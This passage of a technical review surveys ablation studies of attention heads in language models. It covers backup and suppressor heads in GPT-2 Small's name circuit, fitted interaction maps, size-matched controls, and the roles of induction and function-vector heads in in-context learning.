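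Outside this circuit, there is no list of known backups to check the score against. Gong and colleagues removed a primary set, held each remaining head at its output from the intact model, and counted any further loss as repair by that head. They did this for name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, with three variations of each. The score's rank correlation with measured repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged 0.123. It was about 0.20 for name movers and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. Many heads may repair almost nothing, which would make their ranking mostly noise and lower the correlation. Even so, a score this weakly correlated with repair can't predict how much each head will compensate.

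The researchers tested eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on text made of random tokens repeated once. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by the score. This did from 1.9 times (Pythia-160M) to 22.5 times (Qwen2.5-7B) as much damage as removing the same four heads with ten random ones.

Other ways of choosing the ten heads did about as well. The average factor was 6.7 for conditional co-ablation, and 6.6 and 6.9 for two gradient-based scores that used only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation did the most damage in four of the eight models, but taking the next ten induction heads did more damage than it in three. Because this test measures total damage, it favors any head that matters for repeated text, whether or not it is a backup. The evidence that conditioning finds backups better than methods that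 need less computation therefore comes almost entirely from one circuit in GPT-2 Small.

### Fitting a map of effects from many removals

Erramilli starts with many group removals and works back to the effects of the parts. If a researcher removes heads 2 and 5 together and the effects add, the fall in the margin gives the sum of the two effects but neither one alone. Removing other combinations gives more equations, and solving them together gives each head's effect:

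$$y = Ax + w$$

Each row of $A$ records which components one intervention changed and by how much, $y$ holds the measured results, and $x$ holds the unknown effects. The leftover $w$ includes measurement noise and everything an additive model misses. Erramilli calls this approach mechanistic tomography because it uses many partial views to recover something hidden.

Group interventions reduce the number of experiments needed when only a few components matter. In a small transformer trained on synthetic sequences, Erramilli divided the internal state into 32 parts by layer and token position. Four of them accounted for 98.4% of the total squared effect. The effects estimated from 12 group interventions had a correlation of 0.989 with those measured in 32 individual interventions. The choice of groups still matters, because no analysis can separate the effects of two components that the researcher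 always removes together.

An additive model can't represent a backup or a suppressor, because the effect of removing either one depends on which other components have been removed. Data from more removals would only make the estimates for this wrong model more precise. The remedy is to add a term for the product of two removals, which is nonzero only when both occur. With enough terms, however, a model can fit almost any data, so Erramilli keeps the extra terms only if they improve predictions for removals not used in the fit.

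### Which interaction mattered most

Erramilli applied this to three groups of heads in the IOI circuit: the three name movers, the eight backups and the two negative name movers. The experiment used 256 pairs of names in one sentence template and 240 patterns of mean ablation, ranging from no heads removed to many. Erramilli fitted four fifths of the patterns and used the fit to predict the rest, repeating this with a different fifth held out each time until every pattern had been predicted except the one with no heads removed.

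The starting model had no interactions between groups, but it let each group's effect depend in any way on how many of its heads were missing. Erramilli then added terms that multiply the number of heads removed from one group by the number removed from another.

| Interaction added | Average error (logits) | R² on unseen removals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| Name movers × backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
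| Name movers × negative name movers | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| Backups × negative name movers | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| All three | 0.236 | 0.907 |

Adding an interaction term between the name movers and the heads that suppress them cut the prediction error by a third. Adding the term for the backup heads, the best-known case of compensation, barely reduced the error.

A companion experiment by Erramilli, which removed whole groups of heads, shows why the negative name movers matter so much. Across eight combinations of wording and name order, removing the two negative name movers raised the margin by an average of 2.27 logits, and removing the name movers lowered it by an average of 0.30. If these effects were independent, removing both groups would raise the margin by 1.97. It rose by only 0.14, because most of what the negative heads had been suppressing was gone. The interaction was 1.83 logits,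 compared with about 1.08 between name movers and backups. This ranking held for all eight combinations and under both mean and zero ablation.

Backups matter most when most of the name movers and backups are missing, and few of the 240 patterns come close to that. An interaction that is large in those cases can therefore contribute little to the average prediction. The ranking in the table depends on which removals Erramilli sampled, and the backup term would be more useful to someone who planned to remove whole groups. Even with all the pairwise interactions included, the companion experiment left a three-way interaction of 0.32 logits under mean ablation and 0.60 under zero ablation.

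### A case where addition was enough

In Qwen2.5-7B, Erramilli found no detectable gain from pair terms. The experiment pushed the model's internal state in eight layers along directions that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than removing anything. The measured outcome was the log probability of typical refusal openings minus the log probability of openings that comply.

The fit used pushes at half and full strength, and the test used 128 new combinations of pushes at three-quarter strength on 224 new prompts. The additive model reached an R² of 0.983. Adding terms for all 28 pairs of layers raised this to 0.984 but slightly increased the average error. The estimated effect of these terms on error ranged from 3.6% worse to 5.7% better, so they could still give a modest gain. Erramilli takes this as a reason to keep the simpler model, but doesn't claim that the layers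 don't interact.

This doesn't mean that larger models are more additive, because the two experiments used different methods. The GPT-2 Small experiment deleted heads already known to respond to one another. The Qwen experiment applied pushes of different strengths, fit its predictions to two of them, and tested a strength in between. Predicting the effect of an intermediate strength is usually easier than predicting the effect of a deletion.

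Whether effects add also depends on how a researcher divides the model into parts. Erramilli demonstrates this with models compiled from short programs that detect the letter A followed by B. When the parts were the labels for the previous and current letters, an additive model explained only about half of the variation in the detector, and including product terms explained all of it. For the same program, an additive model was enough when the parts included the finished detector.

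### Controls of matched size

Extra damage from a group removal may have a cause other than lost compensation. A large disturbance can push a model into a state where everything works badly, and two moderate disturbances might do this together even if neither does alone.

To measure that effect, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) introduces a control for MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the image as a sequence. Replacing a block's output with its average changes the residual stream by some vector. The control adds the same vector with its entries shuffled, so the change has the same length and location but is unrelated to what the block computed.

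Removing single blocks from the smallest MambaVision model reduced accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and the control did almost as much damage. In DeiT-Small, a classifier built only from attention layers, some real removals did up to 4.2 points more damage than their controls, so the method can detect lost content when it matters.

When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks from the smallest model, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. Their stricter control applies the same shuffle to every block in a stage of the network, so disturbances that reinforced each other in the removal still do in the control. It lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, 2.5 times the sum of the losses from the separate controls. Across three model sizes and both types of block, removing a group lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times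 the sum of the separate losses, compared with 1.4 to 2.5 times for these controls. Some compounding therefore occurs with any disturbance of that size, but most of it depended on what the blocks computed.

For pairs of blocks, the controls explained much more, and only one of the four most strongly interacting pairs did significantly more joint damage than its control. A positive pair interaction is therefore weak evidence of compensation unless a similar disturbance produces a smaller one. These experiments also counted correct classifications, which change only when the top answer flips. Several small losses can add up to a flip even if no component compensates for another.

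Matched controls support the language-model results better. Gong and colleagues found that the effects of removing random sets were roughly additive. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), zeroing four heads in the first layer of a trained transformer cut accuracy on a test task from 84.3% to 15.1%. The losses from zeroing each head separately add up to 36.6 points, about half of the joint loss. Zeroing four other heads in the same layer left accuracy at 84.7%, although it raised the model's general prediction error almost as much. The joint loss was therefore specific to the task rather than a sign of general damage.

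A control can't fix an ablation that removes the wrong thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows that zeroing entries in a layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together doesn't isolate one head. On a copying task, the effects of this common shortcut were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct removal (correlation 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

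Very large groups also can't be matched with a separate control group. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* tested a community of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. A control of the same size in the same layers had to share 222 heads with it, and removing that control eliminated 90.5% of the gain from repeated text.

### Cost, prior knowledge and new prompts

Conditional co-ablation takes relatively little compute because the amount needed grows with the number of heads instead of the number of combinations. On 48 prompts, scoring every head took Gong and colleagues about 6 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 6 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B on a single graphics processor. Testing every pair would require 10,296 removals in GPT-2 Small and 523,776 in a model with 1,024 heads. Fitting a model to the results of group removals can greatly reduce the number of tests when few of the model's terms matter.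 In an artificial system with 64 components and four real effects among 2,080 possible ones, Erramilli recovered the effects with 64 to 72 group measurements. Real models may have many more small interactions, which would reduce the saving.

Both methods need a good starting guess. Conditional co-ablation found the backups about equally well when given only one of the three name movers, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.94 to 0.74. Name movers are fairly easy to identify in advance from their direct effects. Heads that work through later heads are harder to find, and a search based on single removals could miss them. Erramilli took the groups from earlier studies of the circuit, and the fit only tested the relations between them.

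The results also carry over unevenly to new prompts. Erramilli's three interactions kept the same order of size across the eight combinations of wording and name order, but their sizes are less stable. Under zero ablation, the interaction between name movers and backups averaged 1.27 logits in that study, while Gong and colleagues' measurements give 0.72 for the same eleven heads in the same model. Part of this gap probably arises because the two studies used different sentences.

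The best score on unseen removals, an R² of 0.907, came from one template, so it doesn't show whether the fitted map would work on other kinds of sentences. Recalibrating the map with a few new removals might be enough to make it work on them. In Erramilli's synthetic model, eight test interventions were enough to estimate a single scaling factor that corrected most of the error in gradient-based predictions. But that correction was for stronger interventions on the same kind of data, and Erramilli didn't test whether a similar one would transfer the IOI map to new sentences.

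## Removing the heads behind in-context learning

The effect of removing heads is harder to predict for in-context learning than for the name task, because no single known circuit accounts for in-context learning and researchers measure it in at least two ways. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* compares the prediction errors at the 50th and 500th tokens. Most later studies use few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers a new case correctly after several worked examples in the prompt. Removal experiments have concentrated on induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and function-vector heads, which write a compact representation of the task shown in the examples.

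### A score that can improve when the model gets worse

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* zeroed one attention head at a time in small models and recorded the prediction errors on 10,000 texts. The models had one to six layers and 12 heads per layer, some with MLP layers and some without. In the models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing a single head of another kind usually appeared to increase in-context learning.

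The paper's explanation is that a model can often predict a token from either general knowledge of language or earlier text. If removing a head damages the general knowledge, earlier text can improve the predictions more. In an invented example, the intact model has an error of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, for a score of −0.4. Removing a head raises the errors to 3.3 and 2.8. The model now predicts worse at both positions, but its score of −0.5 counts as more in-context learning.

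The ablation method also limits what the results can show about self-repair. The researchers ran each model once to record where every head attended, then ran it again with one head zeroed and the recorded attention held fixed. Later heads therefore could not respond by attending to different tokens, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do when the name movers are removed. Fixing the attention also hides some dependencies. For example, an induction head still attends to the right token when the previous-token head it depends on is zeroed.

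In a model without MLPs, fixing the attention patterns makes the rest of the computation nearly linear, so the logits are close to a sum of each head's contribution. The paper is more cautious about models with MLPs, where it describes in-context learning as a complicated function of which heads are missing, not a sum. Removing a head might disrupt neurons tuned to its average output, even if the head did nothing useful. An MLP might also rely on two heads but work reasonably well with either one. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one particular induction head moved the score in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected, and they did not explain why.

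"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of its larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The compute needed to remove every head in turn grows roughly as the 1.33 power of model size, so doubling the size multiplies it by about 2.5. For those models, the case that induction heads drive in-context learning rested mainly on correlations, such as induction heads forming in the same period of training in which in-context learning improved.

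### Several heads that can each do most of the task

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, small enough that they could check every head. Each input showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then a third image of one of the two characters, and the model had to give the matching label. The researchers assigned labels at random for each input, so the model could succeed only by using the examples. It reached 99.99% accuracy.

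All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads, and head 3 was the strongest. Removing any one of the other seven had almost no effect on accuracy, and removing head 3 lowered it by only one to two percentage points. Singh and colleagues then removed every second-layer head except one. With only head 3, accuracy was again about 98%. Several other heads also did well alone, and a head's accuracy alone correlated with how strongly it attended to the right label.

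The seven weaker heads can therefore together make up for the loss of head 3, as Singh and colleagues put it, but this is redundancy, not self-repair. All eight heads run in parallel in the last layer, so none can respond to the removal of another, and only the final normalization can change. The answer stays the same because the seven heads already provided enough margin.

Singh and colleagues did not use dropout, so it does not explain the redundancy. They also trained the model from scratch once for each second-layer head, with only that head active in the layer. Every version eventually learned the task nearly perfectly, but more slowly than the full model. Extra heads may therefore remain because they sped up learning, even though the finished model could do without most of them. Singh and colleagues warn that researchers who rely only on knockouts may wrongly conclude that redundant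 components do not perform a function.

### Removing the strongest 1% or 3%

In large models, removing a few induction heads can do far more damage. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens repeated several times and ranked its heads by how much they attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. They then mean-ablated the top 1% or 3% of heads, replacing each head's output with its average over 500 long texts. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

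Some of their tasks used patterns that are rare in ordinary text. In one, the model labeled four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, it labeled pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal. This table gives accuracy in percent. Prompts contained ten examples for two-class tasks, where guessing would give 50%, and twenty for four-class tasks, where it would give 25%.

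| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two classes | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four classes | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
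| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two classes | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four classes | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, but the loss was not proportional to the number of heads removed. In Llama, removing three times as many heads raised the loss on two-class word pairs from 3.2 points to 30.0. On repeated letters, removing the first 1% had already brought Llama's accuracy close to guessing, so it could not fall much further. InternLM2 lost 14.7 points on repeated letters after the first removal and only 0.9 more after the second, though it was still far above guessing. Redundancy, self-repair or a separate mechanism could each explain that plateau.

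Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to the tokens an induction head would look for. This did about as much damage as removing the heads, or somewhat less, in Llama, but usually more in InternLM2. Blocking the pattern in the top 3% of heads reduced accuracy on repeated letters to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when those heads' outputs were replaced with their averages. The researchers conclude that the heads depend on this attention pattern. But the extra damage may arise simply because a blocked head still distributes its attention over the remaining tokens and so writes information from the wrong places, while a mean-ablated head writes a constant.

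On ordinary language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, the gain from in-context learning is the model's accuracy with ten examples minus its accuracy with none. Removing the top 1% of induction heads from Llama cut this gain by 63.8% on a task about whether sentences are subjective, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads. On sentiment it cut the gain by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. Like the in-context learning score, the gain is a difference, so it can shrink because accuracy without examples rose. On one InternLM2 task, removing random heads reduced the gain more than removing induction heads did, partly because removing random heads had improved accuracy without examples.

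### Induction heads against function-vector heads

Crosbie and Shutova did not check whether some of the heads they removed were also function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two types in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random text, and a function-vector score, which takes three steps:

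1. Average the head's output over many prompts that each contain ten examples of a task.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and record how much the model's score for the right answer rises.

In symbols, with $\tilde{p}$ for the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}$ for the average output of head $a$, and $f$ for the model's score for the right answer,

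$$\text{function-vector score} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}) - f(\tilde{p})$$

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of the model's heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score. Training may explain why the scores were related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000, and many heads that became function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads.

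They then mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, chosen by one score or the other, and measured accuracy with ten examples per prompt on 19 tasks that they had not used to compute the function-vector scores. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was larger in larger models. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and its effect approached that of removing function-vector heads as more heads were removed.

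The groups of induction heads and function-vector heads overlap more as they grow, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment "with exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function-vector score and took the next one on the list. When they removed function-vector heads, they skipped the top 2% by induction score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. Results were similar when they set a head's output to zero or replaced it with that of another randomly chosen head. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types mattered about equally.

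The ranking also changed with the measure. On the in-context learning score, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models got larger. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure explains most of the conflict between their results and earlier claims that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning.

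### What exclusion does to the measurement

Let $i$ be the induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed with exclusion, and let $b$ be the heads with high function-vector scores that they skipped. Ignoring the few heads that took the place of the skipped ones, the damage from removing induction heads without exclusion is

$$\Delta(ib) = \Delta(i) + \Delta(b) + I_{ib}$$

where $I_{ib}$ is the interaction between the two groups. Removal with exclusion measures $\Delta(i)$, which was small. Yin and Steinhardt infer that the damage in the first experiment came mostly from heads that belong to both types, which means from $\Delta(b)$. A large $I_{ib}$ would produce the same results. If the skipped heads can cover for the other induction heads, then removing $i$ alone does little damage, although those heads may be contributing all the time. Removing the skipped heads by themselves would separate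 the two cases, and it would need only one more ablation for each group size.

The comparison also slightly favors function-vector heads. The researchers identified these heads by their effect on few-shot tasks and tested them on other few-shot tasks, but they identified induction heads by where the heads attend in random text. A head can attend to the expected token and have little effect on the output, so the list of induction heads may contain more heads that do not matter. The function-vector score also measures the effect of restoring a component, while ablation measures the effect of removing one, and in the name circuit these two measures rank heads very differently.

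These points weaken the conclusion that induction heads hardly matter for few-shot learning, but they do not explain the damage from removing function-vector heads, which persisted when the induction heads stayed in place. They also do not fully reconcile the results with those of Crosbie and Shutova. The two studies tested different models, and recognizing "X H X H" may depend more on literal matching than the language tasks do. Crosbie and Shutova blocked attention to the labels, which would also disable a function-vector head that reads the task from the labels.

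The scores did not predict how much damage a removal would do in a given model. Llama 2 had very low function-vector scores, and Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B had unusually high ones. Across the 12 models, the scores showed no clear trend with size, so they would not have predicted that the damage from removing function-vector heads, relative to induction heads, grew with size.

### Writers and cancellers

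Some of the heads that respond to the examples push against the right answer. Wang (2026, not the Wang of the name-mover study) looked for them in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*. Each prompt gave four pairs of digits from 0 to 7, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule, and then a fifth pair to label. In the tasks Wang calls hierarchical, the rule compared the digits or their sum with a threshold or checked whether the digits were equal. In the tasks Wang calls modular, it tested whether the sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The two families of tasks and three models make six settings.

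Wang first listed heads with large direct effects on the answer, including those whose effects depended on the example labels. Wang then tested each head on pairs of prompts with the same final digits but different rules. The test restored the head's direct contribution from the original prompt in a run on the changed prompt, and measured what share of the difference between the two runs this recovered. A head that moved the answer at least 5% of the way toward the original result is a "writer", and one that moved it at least 5% in the other direction is a "canceller". Across the six settings there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it appeared in both families.

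Wang then removed each group on 500 new prompts per setting. This table gives accuracy in percent.

| Setting | Intact | Cancellers, zero ablation | Cancellers, mean ablation | Writers, zero ablation | Writers, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 54.6 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 49.4 | 49.2 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 57.6 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 41.6 | 43.0 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 60.8 | 65.4 | 62.8 | 53.6 | 56.2 |
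| Modular, 410M | 55.6 | 59.0 | 58.4 | 54.8 | 59.6 |
| Modular, 1B | 54.6 | 58.2 | 56.4 | 31.2 | 63.4 |
| Modular, 1.4B | 56.2 | 59.8 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 63.0 |

Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six settings, while mean ablation changed it by −0.2 to +7.4 points. The effect of removing writers depended much more on whether they were zeroed or mean-ablated. In the modular setting with Pythia-1B, zeroing them reduced accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, while mean ablation increased it to 63.4%.

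The intact models also performed poorly. If Wang drew digits and rules evenly, the rule's condition is false about 61% of the time in the hierarchical family and 71% in the modular one, so a model that ignored the examples and always gave the label for "false" would beat the intact models in nearly every setting. Always giving the other label in the modular family would be right about 29% of the time, close to the 31.2% accuracy after zeroing. Some of the changes in accuracy may therefore reflect a shift toward one label rather than better or worse use of the examples.

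Wang's other measure, the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, was more consistent. In every setting and under both kinds of ablation, it rose when the cancellers were removed and fell when the writers were removed. In Pythia-410M on the hierarchical task, zeroing the writers changed it by −0.25 nats (units of log probability) and zeroing the cancellers by +0.29. Zeroing both changed it by almost 0, so a researcher who removed the whole group at once would have concluded that these heads did nothing.

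The effects of removing the writers and the cancellers were nearly additive. Under zero ablation, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by at most 0.09 nats. Under mean ablation, the difference reached 0.17 nats, in Pythia-1B on the hierarchical task. By Wang's zero-ablation figures, removing the cancellers after the writers still had 80% to 150% of its usual effect, depending on the setting. In the name circuit, by contrast, removing the name movers takes away most of what the negative name movers were suppressing.

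The cancellers therefore seem to oppose the right answer mostly on their own, rather than in response to earlier heads' predictions as a copy suppressor does. Wang's other evidence supports this. For the strongest canceller in each setting, shuffling the information it read from different tokens while holding its attention fixed removed 52% to 83% of its opposition, so its output depended on the prompt's content and on which content it combined.

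A canceller's role also depends on the task. When Wang gave Pythia-410M four examples of words and their opposites, zeroing the cancellers from the hierarchical task lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so as a group they were supporting that answer. On prompts about countries and their capitals, the group opposed the right answer again.

It is also unclear whether these are function-vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's sense. Wang chose candidates by their direct effect on the labels rather than by the function-vector score, and did not measure how much the two selections overlap.

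### Whether later components repair induction heads

Rushing and Nanda remark anecdotally that induction heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair, but they published no measurements to support this. A test would compare the total effect of removing an induction head with the head's direct effect, using text where the head copies a token straight into the prediction. None of the in-context learning studies here reports that comparison.

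Some of their results fit the remark. Removing about ten heads from Llama-3-8B cut its accuracy on repeated letters most of the way to chance, so later components did not restore the correct answer there. Removing the induction heads from the name circuit also did a lot of damage, but those heads work mainly through later heads and have little direct effect on the output for other components to repair.

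Other results suggest some repair must happen. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor in GPT-2 Small, also opposes the predictions of induction heads, so removing those heads should weaken its suppression, which counts as self-repair. The size of this effect is unknown. Small losses after removal are weaker evidence of repair because redundancy can also cause them, as it did in the model Singh and colleagues trained.

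*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* cannot show how much later heads compensate for removed ones, because its experiments hold attention fixed, which prevents one of the main ways heads compensate. Repeating the experiments with attention free to change would test this directly. In a small model without MLPs, any difference between the two results would come from heads attending to different tokens after the removal. Some of those heads might be compensating, while others might have lost information they needed.

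### Why one removal cannot give the size of an effect

In an invented example, a head adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.8 because changes in later layers make up the other 1.2. A forecaster wants to know what would happen if the head's signal were twice as strong.

One possibility is that a later component always opposes the head in fixed proportion, writing −0.6 for every 1.0 that the head writes, and nothing else changes. The other is that a backup contributes nothing while the head works normally and adds 1.2 once the head is removed.

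| Head's signal | Opposition | Total with opposition | Backup | Total with backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 (normal) | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 4.0 (doubled) | −2.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 4.0 |

Removing the head causes a drop of 0.8 in both cases. Doubling its signal adds 0.8 with proportional opposition but 2.0 with the backup, so the same ablation result is consistent with predictions that differ by a factor of 2.5.

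Real models seem to have both opposition and backup. When the name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small were knocked out, weaker suppression supplied about 39% of the repair from later components. If the mix were the same here, opposition would account for 0.47 of the 1.2 and the backup for 0.73, and doubling the signal would add about 1.5.

Weakening the head instead of removing it might not distinguish backup from proportional opposition. If the backup fades out evenly as the head returns to normal strength, it contributes 0.6 when the head's signal is 1.0, for a total of 1.6, which is 0.4 below normal. With proportional opposition, the total at that strength is 0.4, also 0.4 below normal. The two cases differ only above normal strength, and the doses in the study by Ahmad and colleagues never went above it. Patrawala and colleagues did go above it, but they measured the direction of whole layer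 outputs, not the effect on an answer. Measuring the later components in the intact model would also distinguish the two cases.

Adding examples to a prompt is one way to strengthen the signal that these heads receive, and Crosbie and Shutova tested prompts with five and ten. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of induction heads lowered the score on repeated letters by 5.4 points with five examples and by 31.6 points with ten. The intact model improved from 67.3% to 91.3% with the extra examples, while the ablated model did not improve. On two-class word pairs, the drop shrank from 11.0 points with five examples to 3.2 with ten, because both models came close to a perfect score. If the drop had grown in proportion to the number of examples, it would have been about 11 points for the letters and 22 for the word pairs with ten examples.

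Single-head effects also don't reliably predict the effect of removing a group of heads. In Wang's hierarchical setting with Pythia-410M, the writers' separate effects in the paired prompts add up to 2.3 times those of the cancellers, but when Wang zeroed each group, the cancellers had the slightly larger effect. In the modular setting with Pythia-1B, the ratio of the writers' effect to the cancellers' was 3.0 from the single-head effects and 4.8 from the group removals. The roles Wang assigned correctly predicted the direction of every group's effect on new prompts, but not its size.

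None of these five studies used a circuit to predict the size of an in-context effect before measuring it. Erramilli's fitted map did predict the size of the effects of unseen removals, but only for the name task and after many removals of the same heads. Singh and colleagues came closest to a forecast about in-context learning, but it concerns timing rather than size. They divided the induction circuit into parts and trained each part with the others held in their fully trained state. Using more kinds of image slowed the part that matches the new image to an earlier one, and using more labels slowed the part that copies the label. Both changes also made the full model learn the task later. The parts learned much faster alone than together, so Singh and colleagues suggest that researchers might be able to predict how a change in the data would affect a model without training it in full.
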